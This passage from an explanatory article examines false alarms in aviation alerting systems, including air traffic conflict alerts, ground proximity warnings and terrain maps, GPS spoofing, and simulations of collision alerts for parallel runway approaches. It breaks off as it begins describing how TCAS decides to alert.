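Most of the laboratory evidence has this limitation. The lowest PPV in any of these experiments is 10%, in the study by Manzey and colleagues. Testing rare failures would take too long. With Dixon and colleagues' 30-second trials and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a participant would wait more than eight hours, on average, for the first real failure.

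Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that warned controllers, during ordinary work, of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding later. In a companion paper on a nearly identical set of alerts, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same team found that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at facilities with more false alerts.

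The likely reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the same aircraft on radar and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. That also makes many alerts unnecessary even when the conflict is real. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in centers handling aircraft between airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%.

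Manzey and colleagues tested the value of such independent information. In four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm system whose PPV ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check the alarms, most of them left a substantial number unanswered at PPVs of 50% or less. This effect shrank greatly when they could look at the underlying data, even if checking took more effort, although the workload from other tasks did make a difference. Checking also takes time, as the slow responses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment suggest, and a driver about to hit another car may not have time to check.

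Some controllers also face PPVs far below 55%. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that one West African system produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. That is a PPV below 1%, so the American results offer little reassurance about such a system.

### Switching off the alarm in Los Angeles

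On 26 July 2006, a regional jet that had just landed at Los Angeles International Airport taxied onto a second runway, into the path of a turboprop that was taking off. The tower's ground radar system, AMASS, could sound an alarm when two aircraft came too close. The aircraft still appeared on the screen, but officials had switched off the sound after a false alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just Seconds From Disaster at LAX*.

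Controller Michael Darling saw the jet cross the line and shouted a warning over the radio, and the turboprop's pilot pulled up early. The tower initially estimated that the turboprop cleared the jet by less than 50 feet, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the gap at less than 150 feet. In *We Guide You Home* (2016), the controllers' union, NATCA, credits Darling with calling the turboprop when many people would have called the jet first.

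Nobody knows whether the alarm would have led to a better result. Controllers told the newspaper that it might have given them a chance to stop the takeoff, but some experts doubted that AMASS gave enough time to respond. Officials had turned off the audible alarm after one false alert, which in effect moved it to the bottom left corner of its ROC curve, where there are no false alarms and no hits.

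In an earlier case, after a runway mix-up at LAX in November 2004, the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Runway Mix-Up at LAX Is Investigated* reported that the FAA had taken the warning system out of service because of a false alarm a few weeks earlier. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes two disasters from 1987. Someone had turned off an audible alarm on an American warship before an Iraqi jet attacked it and killed 37 sailors, and investigators of a fatal train collision near Baltimore found tape over the warning whistle in the cab. In both, the reported complaint was about the noise. People can therefore disable an alert because it is irritating, even if it is usually true.

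### Graded alerts

Drivers in Jones's study did better when a mild early alert came before the serious one. Two alert levels can also show how strong the evidence is, with a caution for moderate evidence and a warning for strong evidence, so that operators can keep working during a caution. But experiments on two-level alerts have had mixed results.

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants do a tracking task while an automatic monitor indicated how likely it was that a set of numbers contained a signal. The display helped participants detect the signal when tracking was difficult, and it did not affect their tracking. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

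Wickens and Colcombe expected a similar benefit for their pilots but did not find one. They compared the single alert with a version that announced "traffic" for borderline cases and "conflict" for clear ones. The extra level made no overall difference to how quickly or accurately pilots detected conflicts. In the first experiment it increased their tracking error by 7%, and in the second it reduced their accuracy when tracking was difficult.

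Their event counts may explain this. In the first experiment, the top level of the graded alert was true in 30 of 37 cases (81%), barely more than the 78% for the single alert. In the second experiment, the two rates were nearly equal. The extra level therefore gave pilots another signal to interpret but hardly any more reason to trust the most serious one.

For a rare hazard, two alert levels would differ much more in how often they are true. If the detector in the example gave a caution at 1.5 and a warning at 3.39, half the warnings would be true but fewer than 1% of the cautions would be. Operators could reasonably stop other work to respond to a warning. But they would still get about 6,700 cautions, and 58 of the 100 hazards would trigger only a caution. The scheme works only if people can notice that many cautions with little effort and still catch the few that are true.

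### When people choose the warnings themselves

People who buy or adjust alerting systems also misjudge false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) measured in the laboratory how much people would pay for warnings of a harmful event whose probability they knew. People did not lower their offers enough to reflect the cost of additional false alarms when the event was unlikely, or of additional misses when it was likely. Neither attitudes to risk nor trouble with Bayes' rule fully explained this. The results fitted best with a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and misses as interchangeable.

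When the hazard is rare, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds many false alerts. A buyer who overlooks this tends to accept a system that produces too many, and the operators discover the problem later.

Botzer and colleagues tested what information helps people set alert thresholds. Engineering students set the threshold of an alert for faulty products, knowing how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. Some also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each setting, and others saw how often an alert would be correct (the PPV) and how often the absence of one would be correct (the NPV). No group found the best thresholds, but the students who saw the PPV and NPV came closest.

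## Ground proximity warnings: fewer false alerts from a terrain map

Moving a threshold only trades false alarms for misses. Reducing both requires better evidence, as in the system that warns airline pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The first version, from the 1970s, relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and the next version, from the 1990s, added a terrain map.

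Ground proximity warnings are meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew of a working aircraft fly it into a hillside, water or an obstacle without realizing the danger in time. Darkness or cloud usually contributes. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and struck a mountain. That month the FAA published a rule requiring a ground proximity warning system (GPWS) on large turbine-powered airliners.

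### What a radio altimeter can't show

A radio altimeter bounces radio waves off the ground below to measure the aircraft's height above it. A GPWS combines this with barometric readings and works out how fast the height is changing. Phillips (1999), in *Descriptions of Flight Paths for Selected Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT) Aircraft*, lists five conditions that trigger a warning:

- The aircraft is descending too fast.
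- The gap between the aircraft and the ground is closing too fast.
- The aircraft loses height after takeoff or after an abandoned landing.
- It is too low and the landing gear or flaps are not set for landing.
- It drops too far below the radio beam that guides it down to the runway.

The second condition causes the most trouble. Ground that is rising quickly below the aircraft may keep rising into its path or level off safely beneath it, and the altimeter gives the same readings in both cases until the last moment. The ground in front of a steep mountain may hardly rise until the aircraft is almost there, so the warning comes late.

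Landing is another weak point. Every landing is a descent to the ground, so designers suppressed some of the warnings once the gear and flaps were down. A crew descending steadily towards a spot short of the runway could then get no warning, as happened on a FedEx Boeing 727 that hit trees near Tallahassee, Florida, in 2002.

### Early false warnings and the accident record

*Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, issued in 1981 by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, describes how the early systems eroded pilots' trust. At one stage, nuisance and other unwanted warnings occurred on one in every 10 approaches. Crews began checking their instruments before acting. Boeing had found that pilots normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds, but recordings showed that they took 5 to 15 seconds or longer to respond to a ground proximity warning.

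In 1978, a Boeing 727 approaching Pensacola, Florida, kept descending for nine seconds while the warning sounded. The flight engineer then switched it off, wrongly believing he had been told to, and the aircraft hit the water. The NTSB believed that a prompt response would have prevented the crash.

Accidents nevertheless became much rarer. Porter and Loomis (1981), in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, counted 17 accidents of this kind among airliners in the United States or belonging to US carriers in 1971–75, and two in 1976–80. In one of the two, the crew ignored a GPWS alarm. Porter and Loomis put the probability of such a decline occurring by chance at less than seven in a million.

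That figure matches a calculation that treats 17 as the true long-run average for a five-year period. If the first count was also partly luck, the probability is about 1 in 2,700, which is still small. But the FAA acted after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely anyway.

Air traffic controllers also got a low-altitude warning on their radar in the same period. In incident reports from 1976 to 1980, Porter and Loomis found 10 cases in which GPWS gave the first warning and 8 in which the radar system did. They judged that each system had prevented three disasters. GPWS clearly helped, but it does not account for the whole fall from 17 accidents to two.

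### Adding a map

The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) arrived in 1996. It looks up the aircraft's position, ideally taken from GPS, in a worldwide database of terrain, obstacles and runways. Regulators use the broader term "terrain awareness and warning system" (TAWS). *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), from the airlines' trade association IATA, describes two main additions.

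A look-ahead function continually calculates two volumes of airspace in front of the aircraft, one for a caution and one for a more urgent warning. If mapped ground or an obstacle falls within either volume, the system issues the corresponding alert.

The other is the terrain clearance floor, a minimum height that increases with distance from the nearest runway. An aircraft that sinks below it triggers an alert even with its gear and flaps set for landing. Near Tallahassee, the current version would have given about 20 seconds' warning, according to *Indispensable Upgrades* (Bateman, 2008). Bateman worked for Honeywell, which makes EGPWS, and won awards for developing both systems.

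In March 2000, the FAA required TAWS on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, and gave operators until 29 March 2005 to fit it to aircraft already in service. By then, two studies for the FAA had found that TAWS could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed, according to SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006). The studies assumed that the equipment was installed and working in these past accidents, so their results are an optimistic estimate of its hit rate in service.

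### One descent, two warnings

On 1 January 1985, an Eastern Air Lines Boeing 727 was descending towards La Paz, Bolivia, at night in cloud. It had strayed off its route, and it hit Mount Illimani at 19,600 feet. Phillips gives the height of the aircraft and of the ground beneath it along the last few miles. The times in this table assume that the aircraft was flying at 360 knots, or one nautical mile every 10 seconds.

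| Time before impact | Height above the ground below | GPWS | EGPWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 11,200 ft | No reading of the ground | First alert |
| 30 s | 7,100 ft | No reading of the ground | Alert continues |
| 17 s | 4,300 ft | No reading of the ground | Alert continues |
| 9 s | 2,500 ft | Earliest possible warning | Alert continues |
| 5 s | 1,800 ft | Warning | Alert continues |

The GPWS column assumes a radio altimeter that reads up to about 2,500 feet, which is typical for an airliner. The EGPWS column uses the one-minute warning Lopez reported for that system and assumes the map and position are accurate. The flight path is a reconstruction because an expedition to the wreck failed to recover the flight recorders.

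The mountain rose to about 21,000 feet just beyond the point of impact. If the crew took five seconds to respond to the EGPWS alert, they could have reached the height of the summit in time by climbing at roughly 1,000 feet per minute. With the same delay after the GPWS warning, they would have needed to climb at about 7,000 feet per minute, far more than an airliner can sustain at that altitude.

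Now suppose another aircraft is flying level at 3,000 feet and 240 knots. Over one nautical mile, the ground below rises from 500 to 2,000 feet and then levels off. The aircraft clears the higher ground by 1,000 feet, a margin that controllers may use when directing traffic by radar. But for 15 seconds its height above the ground shrinks by 100 feet per second. Judging by the radio altimeter readings alone, at the end of the slope the aircraft would be 10 seconds from impact.

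An early GPWS could easily give a false warning here. Porter and Loomis note that normal radar guidance over undulating ground could produce such warnings routinely. The look-ahead function should not alert, because the map shows that the hill is below the flight path.

*White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) explains that the terrain-map system, EGPWS, ran alongside an unchanged GPWS, and either could issue an alert. Adding a second detector this way can catch more hazards, but it can't remove the first one's false alarms.

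To reduce false alerts, Honeywell also had to restrict the old warning. Software released in 2003 limited the closure-rate warning to heights below 950 feet, to accommodate radar guidance at 1,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft in the example would get no warning from either part of the system. In a system with only a radio altimeter, that limit would make warnings before a mountain come even later. The limit is much safer in a system with a terrain map, because a map-based alert should already have sounded.

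### How far the curves moved

The map changed the evidence from height and closure rate to the predicted gap between the flight path and the ground ahead. A hill that the aircraft will clear can give the same height and closure rate as one it will hit, so the harmless and hazardous curves overlap on those measures. The predicted gap differs between the two hills, which moves the curves apart (d′ rises), so the hit rate can increase while the false-alarm rate falls.

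Bateman put unwanted alerts at less than one per 20,000 flights for aircraft with current software and a direct GPS feed, compared with one in 10 approaches for the early GPWS. If both rates follow the simple bell-curve model, they differ by roughly 2.6 standard deviations. Raising the threshold by that much, without better evidence, would cut a hit rate of 95% to about 17%.

The terrain map doesn't account for the entire drop in false alerts. The NTSB wrote in 1981 that design improvements had already "virtually eliminated" nuisance warnings. Bateman's figure comes from the manufacturer and covers only aircraft equipped as the company recommends.

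The UK CAA's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007) provides independent figures for a whole fleet. The regulator estimated that UK airlines could expect about 26 "hard" warnings, the most urgent kind, per million flights. It found that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones, which gives a PPV of roughly 12%. In the subset of data from flight recordings, 12 of 54 warnings (22%) were genuine. The CAA suspected that crews were under-reporting and misreporting warnings.

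The PPV is only 12% because the hazard is extremely rare. On these figures, a genuine warning occurs on about three flights per million and a false one on about 23. If the system catches 95% of the hazards, its d′ is about 5.7, compared with 3 for the detector in the first section, but most of its warnings are still false.

Because warnings are rare, pilots may be less prone to the cry-wolf effect than the PPV suggests. A pilot who flew 400 times a year would expect one hard warning about every 96 years. Honeywell's 2005 data, which FlightGlobal reported, showed up to 60 warnings per million departures, or one about every 42 years for the same pilot. In the UK recordings, the crews responded to all 12 genuine warnings within the expected time.

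Honeywell's recordings from more than 18 million flights also suggest that pilots respond quickly, most often within two seconds (Darby, 2012, *À la Mode*). But the recorder stops 10 seconds after an alert, so these figures leave out any later responses.

The Flight Safety Foundation cites an Airbus analysis in which the rate of controlled flight into terrain fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. It attributes the drop largely to ground proximity warnings together with better navigation and electronic cockpit displays, but the data don't separate their effects. There were still 42 fatal accidents of this kind in 2008–2017, with 892 deaths.

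### Old maps and missing runways

A terrain map is useful only if it is accurate and the aircraft's position on it is correct. IATA published Honeywell's breakdown of what caused the map-based alerts in its recordings from 1997 to mid-2012, but did not check the analysis independently.

| Cause | Share of map-based alerts |
|---|---|
| Runway missing from the database | 44% |
| Error in the navigation computer's position | 13% |
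| Flying close to terrain in visual conditions | 12% |
| Altimeter set to read zero at the runway, without a correction | 9% |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% |
| Error in the terrain data | 5% |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Other causes | 8% |

Only about one alert in 50 came from the danger the system is meant to detect. In the largest group of alerts, the aircraft was usually making an ordinary landing on a runway missing from an out-of-date database, so the computer treated the landing as a descent into open ground. Honeywell supplied free updates, but Bateman wrote in 2008 that many airlines had never installed one. More than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS also had no direct GPS feed.

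Software and position data matter for the old warnings too. In the same recordings, 98% of closure-rate alerts came from aircraft that had older software, lacked GPS, or lacked a more reliable altitude calculation that uses GPS. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the flights those aircraft made. If they made 90% of the flights, their alert rate was about five times that of the other aircraft, and if they made 60%, it was about 33 times.

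Poor data can cause misses as well as false alarms. In September 2006, a Mexicana Airbus A319 hit power lines about 1,200 metres short of the runway at Zacatecas, Mexico, and its EGPWS gave no alert. The aircraft had neither the latest software nor a direct GPS feed. Bateman calculated that the two together would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' warning.

### False satellite signals

Relying on satellite position has created another source of false alerts. Jamming blocks GPS signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give the wrong position or altitude. The system may then compare the flight path with the wrong terrain and issue a pull-up warning to a crew at a safe height. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists spurious terrain warnings as a common symptom of spoofing. In late November 2026, it ranked the airspace controlled from Ankara as the most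 affected, followed by that of the Emirates.

On 27 July 2025, a Boeing 737-800 near Tel Aviv lost both GPS receivers and its crew received a "Pull Up!" warning, according to the RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again*. Hunt reported in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (2026) that pilots were hearing such warnings increasingly often on routes near conflict zones.

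Nobody seems to have a reliable count. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) gives EASA's total of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and says the true number may be 50 times higher. Figures presented at a workshop of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), show that pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference in recent months, which implies a true total 12 to 38 times the reported one. Both sets of figures cover all interference, only some of which produces a terrain warning.

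Interference could lower the PPV substantially even if it caused spurious hard warnings on only a small share of the flights it affects. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that interference affected 700 to 1,350 flights a day in 2024. Suppose it affects 1,000 of 100,000 daily flights worldwide, and 1% of those 1,000 get a spurious hard warning. That adds 10 warnings a day. At the UK rate, all 100,000 flights would otherwise produce between two and three, so the PPV would fall from about 12% to less than 3%. The 1% is only an assumption. The extra warnings would also be concentrated among crews who fly the affected routes, giving those crews the most reason to stop believing them.

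The effects can outlast the false signal. A 2024 workgroup report circulated by ICAO names the degraded ground proximity warning system as its greatest safety concern, because the system may not work correctly even after GPS returns. The report calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and warns that crews are coming to treat the risk as normal. In data from the 2026 workshop, about 10% of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea were still transmitting a position of unknown quality when they reached the Atlantic. A position problem can therefore persist across a continent, though these data don't show whether the flights' terrain warnings were faulty.

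The radio altimeter does not need satellites, so it still provides a separate check on the ground below. But a crew that disregards the map-based alerts has only about as much protection as crews had in the 1970s, which in the La Paz example means at most nine seconds' warning.

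## Parallel runway approaches: charting collisions against unnecessary alerts

Another aircraft's position is much harder to predict than a mountain's, which can be mapped accurately. Responding to the alert is also riskier. Climbing is nearly always safe for a crew about to hit the ground, but a crew that climbs or turns to avoid another aircraft may cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Engineers who studied landings on parallel runways had to allow for that risk when they chose a threshold.

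Two parallel runways handle the most traffic when aircraft can land on both without waiting for each other. In clear weather, pilots can watch for each other, and *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) reports that US rules allowed such landings on runways as little as 700 feet apart. In cloud, controllers had to track the aircraft on radar and intervene if one strayed towards the other. Engineers call such a deviation a blunder, whether it is a sharp turn or a slow drift. The radar, the controller, the radio call and the pilot all add delay, so the runways had to be at least 4,300 feet apart, or 3,400 feet with faster radar and extra controllers. On closer runways, controllers had to stagger the landings. Landings without staggering are about 30% more productive.

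NASA hoped to reduce the minimum spacing to 2,500 feet by moving the alert into the cockpit. In its experimental system, AILS (Airborne Information for Lateral Spacing), aircraft would broadcast their position, speed and rate of turn to each other. If one blundered, a computer in the other would alert its pilot to break off the landing. At that spacing, a sharp blunder can cause a collision in about 20 seconds.

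### From detection to outcome

An ROC curve shows how well a detector recognizes a hazard, but an alert's benefit also depends on how quickly the pilot reacts and how well the avoiding manoeuvre works. James Kuchar, an engineer at MIT, developed the system operating characteristic (SOC) curve to include all three. Hansman explains that the calculation compares the path the aircraft will follow if no alert sounds with the path it will follow if the pilot responds to an alert. The same detector can therefore have a good SOC curve with one manoeuvre and a poor curve with another.

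Winder and Kuchar sort every encounter between two aircraft into one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | Without an alert, the aircraft would | Alert | With the system, the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection (CR) | pass safely | none | pass safely |
| Missed detection (MD) | collide | none | collide |
| Unnecessary alert (UA) | pass safely | sounds | pass safely |
| Induced collision (IC) | pass safely | sounds | collide |
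| Correct detection (CD) | collide | sounds | pass safely |
| Late alert (LA) | collide | sounds, but too late | collide |

Unnecessary alerts and induced collisions are both false alarms, because the aircraft would have missed each other without the alert. An unnecessary alert leads to an abandoned landing, but an induced collision is a disaster caused by the alerting system.

The SOC curve plots the probability of a successful alert, P(SA), against the probability of a false alarm, P(FA), as the threshold moves:

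P(FA) = (UA + IC) / (MD + UA + IC + CD + LA)

P(SA) = (UA + CD) / (MD + UA + IC + CD + LA)

P(FA) is the share of alert events that are false alarms, because the SOC formulas leave out correct rejections. Winder and Kuchar count a missed detection as an alert event because they reason that the collision is in effect the alert. The false-alarm rate used for ROC curves, despite the similar name, is a share of all harmless occasions, nearly all of which are correct rejections. If the system misses nothing, P(FA) equals 1 minus the PPV. Both P(FA) and the SOC curve therefore depend on the base rate.

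P(SA) needs some care as well. An alert is "successful" if no collision follows, even if none would have happened without it.

The diagonal, where P(SA) equals P(FA), marks a system with no benefit. P(SA) is the chance of avoiding a collision with the alert, and P(FA) is the chance of avoiding one without it. If they are equal, the alert makes no difference. Subtracting one formula from the other shows what the height above the diagonal means:

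P(SA) − P(FA) = (CD − IC) / (MD + UA + IC + CD + LA)

The gap between P(SA) and P(FA) is the number of collisions prevented minus the number caused, as a share of all alerts. Suppose 1,000 alerts consist of 600 unnecessary alerts, 20 induced collisions, 370 correct detections and 10 late alerts. P(FA) is 62% and P(SA) is 97%. There would have been 380 collisions without the system, and there are 30 with it. The difference is 350 collisions per 1,000 alerts, or 35%, which matches the 35-point gap between the two probabilities.

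Even a perfect detector can lie on the diagonal of an SOC graph if pilots always react too late to escape, whereas only a detector that carries no information lies on the diagonal of an ROC graph.

### A climbing turn or a straight climb

NASA had designed AILS around a climb with a 45° turn away from the other runway. Some people preferred a climb straight ahead. It needs less training because it resembles the procedure pilots already use when they abandon a landing, and it keeps the aircraft out of other traffic's way.

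Winder and Kuchar first simulated a 30° blunder with runways 2,500 feet apart and a perfect alert, issued the instant the blunder began. Both manoeuvres kept the aircraft apart, by at least about 700 feet with the climb alone and nearly 2,500 feet with the climbing turn.

Winder and Kuchar then simulated 36,270 encounters at each of four runway spacings, with an imperfect alert. One aircraft flew an ideal approach at 145 knots. The other aircraft, the intruder, followed one of 39 paths that pilots had flown in a simulator, including sharp turns, slow drifts, false starts and normal approaches. They combined these paths with different climb rates and starting positions, and counted a collision whenever the centers of the two aircraft passed within 500 feet. To see whether each alert had been needed, the program also continued the original approach as if no alert had sounded, which nobody can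 do with a real alert.

AILS projected possible paths for the intruder, from a continued turn to straight flight. It alerted if any path came within a protected distance of the other aircraft before a set warning time had passed. Winder and Kuchar varied the distance from 350 to 750 feet and the time from 5 to 25 seconds. Increasing either one lowers the alert threshold and produces more false alarms.

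The table shows the results at NASA's chosen setting for runways 2,500 feet apart: 550 feet, 13 seconds and a 2-second pilot reaction time.

| | Climbing turn | Climb alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blunders that ended in a collision | 0.0131% | 0.499% |
| False alarms during blunders that induced a collision | 0.66% | 25% |

About 30,700 of the encounters involved a blunder, so these percentages correspond to roughly 4 collisions with the climbing turn and 153 with the climb alone. The detector and its false alarms were identical for both manoeuvres. The manoeuvres differ by a factor of about 38 on both measures, as one would expect if every collision at this setting was induced.

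Climbing in response to an alert can induce a collision. An intruder that levels off will pass safely above an aircraft that keeps descending towards its runway, but if the lower aircraft climbs, it may rise into the intruder's path. Turning adds sideways distance, so the escape depends less on predicting the intruder's height correctly.

Adjusting the threshold did little to improve the straight climb's performance. Its SOC curve stayed close to the diagonal at every setting and sometimes dipped below it, while the climbing turn's curve was always above the diagonal. Winder and Kuchar suspect the dips may come partly from their coarse grid of starting positions. Even without the dips, the straight climb was hard to distinguish from having no alerting system.

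### Too many blunders in the test

Blunders made up about 85% of the simulated encounters but are extremely rare in real traffic. Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, quote an estimate of one blunder per 25 million parallel approaches. A simulation with realistic proportions would have taken far too long to run, so Winder and Kuchar analysed blunders and normal approaches separately, except in the SOC curves, where they combined them.

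Adding normal approaches changes the curves only if some of them trigger alerts. In the simulation, none did until the warning time reached about 19 seconds. At shorter warning times, millions more normal approaches would add only correct rejections, which the formulas ignore.

But the simulation included only six recordings of normal approaches, and real ones vary more. If one normal approach in a million triggered a false alarm, there would be 25 false alarms for every blunder. Even if every blunder led to a correct detection, P(FA) would be 96%. Because nearly all these false alarms would be harmless, P(SA) would be close to 100%. The curve would shrink towards the top right corner of the graph, at most 4 percentage points from the diagonal. The simulated curves are useful for comparing the two manoeuvres, but they are little help in estimating how often a pilot should expect an alert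 to be true.

The blunders were also guesses, because hardly any real ones had been recorded. Winder and Kuchar gave every type of blunder equal weight, so a different mix could change the results for either manoeuvre. They also assumed that the pilot obeyed every alert and that controllers never intervened.

### The time it takes to react

The 2-second reaction time may be optimistic. Pilots in NASA's tests usually reacted faster than that, but they had just been trained and knew an alert was likely. A pilot who has not had an alert for years may be slower. The designers of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, allowed 5 seconds for pilots to react.

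When Winder and Kuchar raised the reaction time to 11 seconds, nearly the whole SOC curve for the straight climb fell below the diagonal. The climbing turn still had some benefit at 11 seconds, more than the straight climb had at 2 seconds.

*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applied the same method to rear-end collision warnings for cars, where reaction time was just as important. Uncertainty about how quickly drivers would respond affected performance most, and the expected sensor errors had no significant effect.

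A simple version of the calculation, which Hansman includes in the MIT lectures, shows why:

alert time = (r − d) / v

Here r is the distance to the obstacle, d is the distance the car needs for braking, and v is its speed. The alert time is how long the driver has before braking must begin. At 55 mph, a 1-metre error in measuring r changes the alert time by 0.04 seconds. Drivers' response times vary much more than that. In the distribution used in the lectures, the most common response time is 1.07 seconds, but a long tail of drivers take several seconds. A designer who allows for the slow drivers has to alert everyone earlier, so many of the quicker drivers will get alerts they didn't need.

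Sensors still matter, because the result applies only to errors of the size Kuchar expected, in a simplified rear-end scenario. It doesn't cover errors such as mistaking a roadside sign for a stopped car.

### Three rules for deciding when to alert

AILS alerts when it predicts a collision. Winder and Kuchar (2000) compare this rule with two others in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*.

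The Precision Runway Monitor, the radar system for runways 3,400 feet apart, alerts controllers when an aircraft deviates from procedure by entering a forbidden zone, which is 2,000 feet wide and shown on the display between the runways. The rule is easy to understand, and aircraft that follow the procedure rarely trigger an alert. But the alert doesn't depend on whether anyone is in danger. An aircraft that drifts into the zone far ahead of its neighbour triggers one, while an aircraft that turns sharply towards its neighbour doesn't until it reaches the zone.

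**Predicted collision.** This rule, used in AILS, gives a specific reason for every alert. But it predicts only what will happen if the pilot does nothing. It doesn't show whether the escape will be safe, as the results for the straight climb demonstrate. The rule also relies on knowing how blunders unfold. AILS assumed a smooth turn, perhaps followed by straight flight. Most of the simulated blunders had that form, but real ones might not.

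**Loss of a safe escape.** The system predicts how safe the escape would be if the pilot responded to an alert, and sounds the alert when any further delay would make the escape too dangerous. Until then it can wait, even if the aircraft are on course to collide, which gives the intruder time to correct its path. This method gives less control over false alarms, because an escape can become risky even when the aircraft would have missed each other on their original paths.

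### Alerting at a risk of 1 in 1,000

Carpenter and Kuchar used the safe-escape rule to build a system designed to alert when the probability of a collision during a climbing turn reached 1 in 1,000. Calculating that probability takes thousands of simulated escapes, with random errors in the intruder's measured position, heading and angle of bank. This was too slow in flight, so they calculated the probabilities in advance for 142,128 combinations of position, speed, heading and bank. They reduced the results to a table of distances that a cockpit computer could look up.

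Carpenter and Kuchar tested it in 42,822 simulated approaches in which both aircraft started at the same height. About 1 alert in 250 ended in a collision, four times the intended risk of 1 in 1,000. This rate is imprecise because it comes from only about 12 collisions in roughly 2,900 alerts, but the intended risk would have produced about 3. The older estimate for the Precision Runway Monitor is about the same, although the comparison is loose because that estimate covers only 30° blunders. Carpenter and Kuchar suggest that they simplified the thresholds too much or underestimated how unpredictably an intruder might fly.

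There were no missed detections or late alerts. All the collisions were induced by alerts and happened during the gentler blunders. In three-quarters of them, the intruder had already crossed the line of the other aircraft's runway when the alert sounded, so the escape manoeuvre, a turn away from the neighbouring runway, took the aircraft towards the intruder. Carpenter and Kuchar suggest that the system should perhaps stop alerting once an intruder has crossed that line.

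About half the alerts were false alarms by a strict definition. In more than 80% of these, the aircraft would otherwise have passed within 1,000 feet of each other, and few pilots would complain about an alert in that situation.

In a second test, with aircraft at different heights, the original system sometimes alerted when the intruder was well above or below the other aircraft, because its measure of risk ignored height. Carpenter and Kuchar added a check on the predicted vertical gap. The results below come from more than a million simulated approaches with each version.

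| | Height ignored | Height checked |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches with an unnecessary alert | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Approaches with a collision | 0.024% | 0.025% |
| Collisions per alert | 0.35% | 0.60% |
| P(FA) | 86% | 77% |
| P(SA) | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Height above the diagonal | 13 points | 22 points |

The check removed nearly half the unnecessary alerts and hardly changed the number of collisions. Yet the risk per alert rose by 70%, because nearly the same number of collisions was divided by fewer alerts. A designer could therefore make a system look safer on this measure by adding harmless false alarms. P(SA) has the same flaw, since it equals 1 minus the risk per alert when nothing is missed. Readers of the SOC graph avoid this mistake only if they look at both axes. The improved system is slightly lower on the graph but much further to the left, so it is further above the diagonal.

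### Combining the rules

In their comparison of the three rules, Winder and Kuchar propose combining deviation from procedure with a safe escape. An aircraft would trigger an alert by leaving its normal path, a criterion that pilots and controllers can easily understand. Designers would check beforehand that the neighbouring aircraft would still have a safe escape wherever an intruder might leave that path. Only neighbouring aircraft close enough to be in danger would have to break off their approaches, so controllers would have fewer aircraft to manage afterwards.

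This combination would produce some false alarms that a full prediction could avoid. Winder and Kuchar argue that these would do little harm to trust, because pilots lose confidence in alerts that seem unwarranted, which is not how they would see an alert about an aircraft that has plainly left its path. Lees and Lee's drivers reacted in much the same way to alerts whose cause they could see. Blunders are also so rare that false alarms during them would add almost nothing to the total number of alerts pilots hear. On this view, designers should concentrate on preventing alerts during normal approaches.

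That is a good argument about trust but a less convincing one about safety. In the simulation of the two manoeuvres, some false alarms during blunders caused collisions, though none did during normal approaches. With a climbing turn, fewer than 1 in 100 false alarms during blunders caused a collision, which may be acceptable for the sake of a simpler rule, but with a straight climb 1 in 4 did.

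## Collision alerts between airliners: when is an alert false?

The parallel-runway simulations ran each encounter both with and without the alert, so the engineers could see whether the alert had been needed. Real pilots fly an encounter only once, so it is hard to say which alerts are false, even for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners have carried since the early 1990s.

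### How TCAS decides to alert

Once a second, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and works out their distance, altitude and rough direction from the replies. It then extends the aircraft's current paths in straight lines, as Kuchar and Drumm explain in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007). The FAA's booklet on TCAS defines two times, which engineers call tau:

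time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

time to equal altitude = height difference / vertical closing speed

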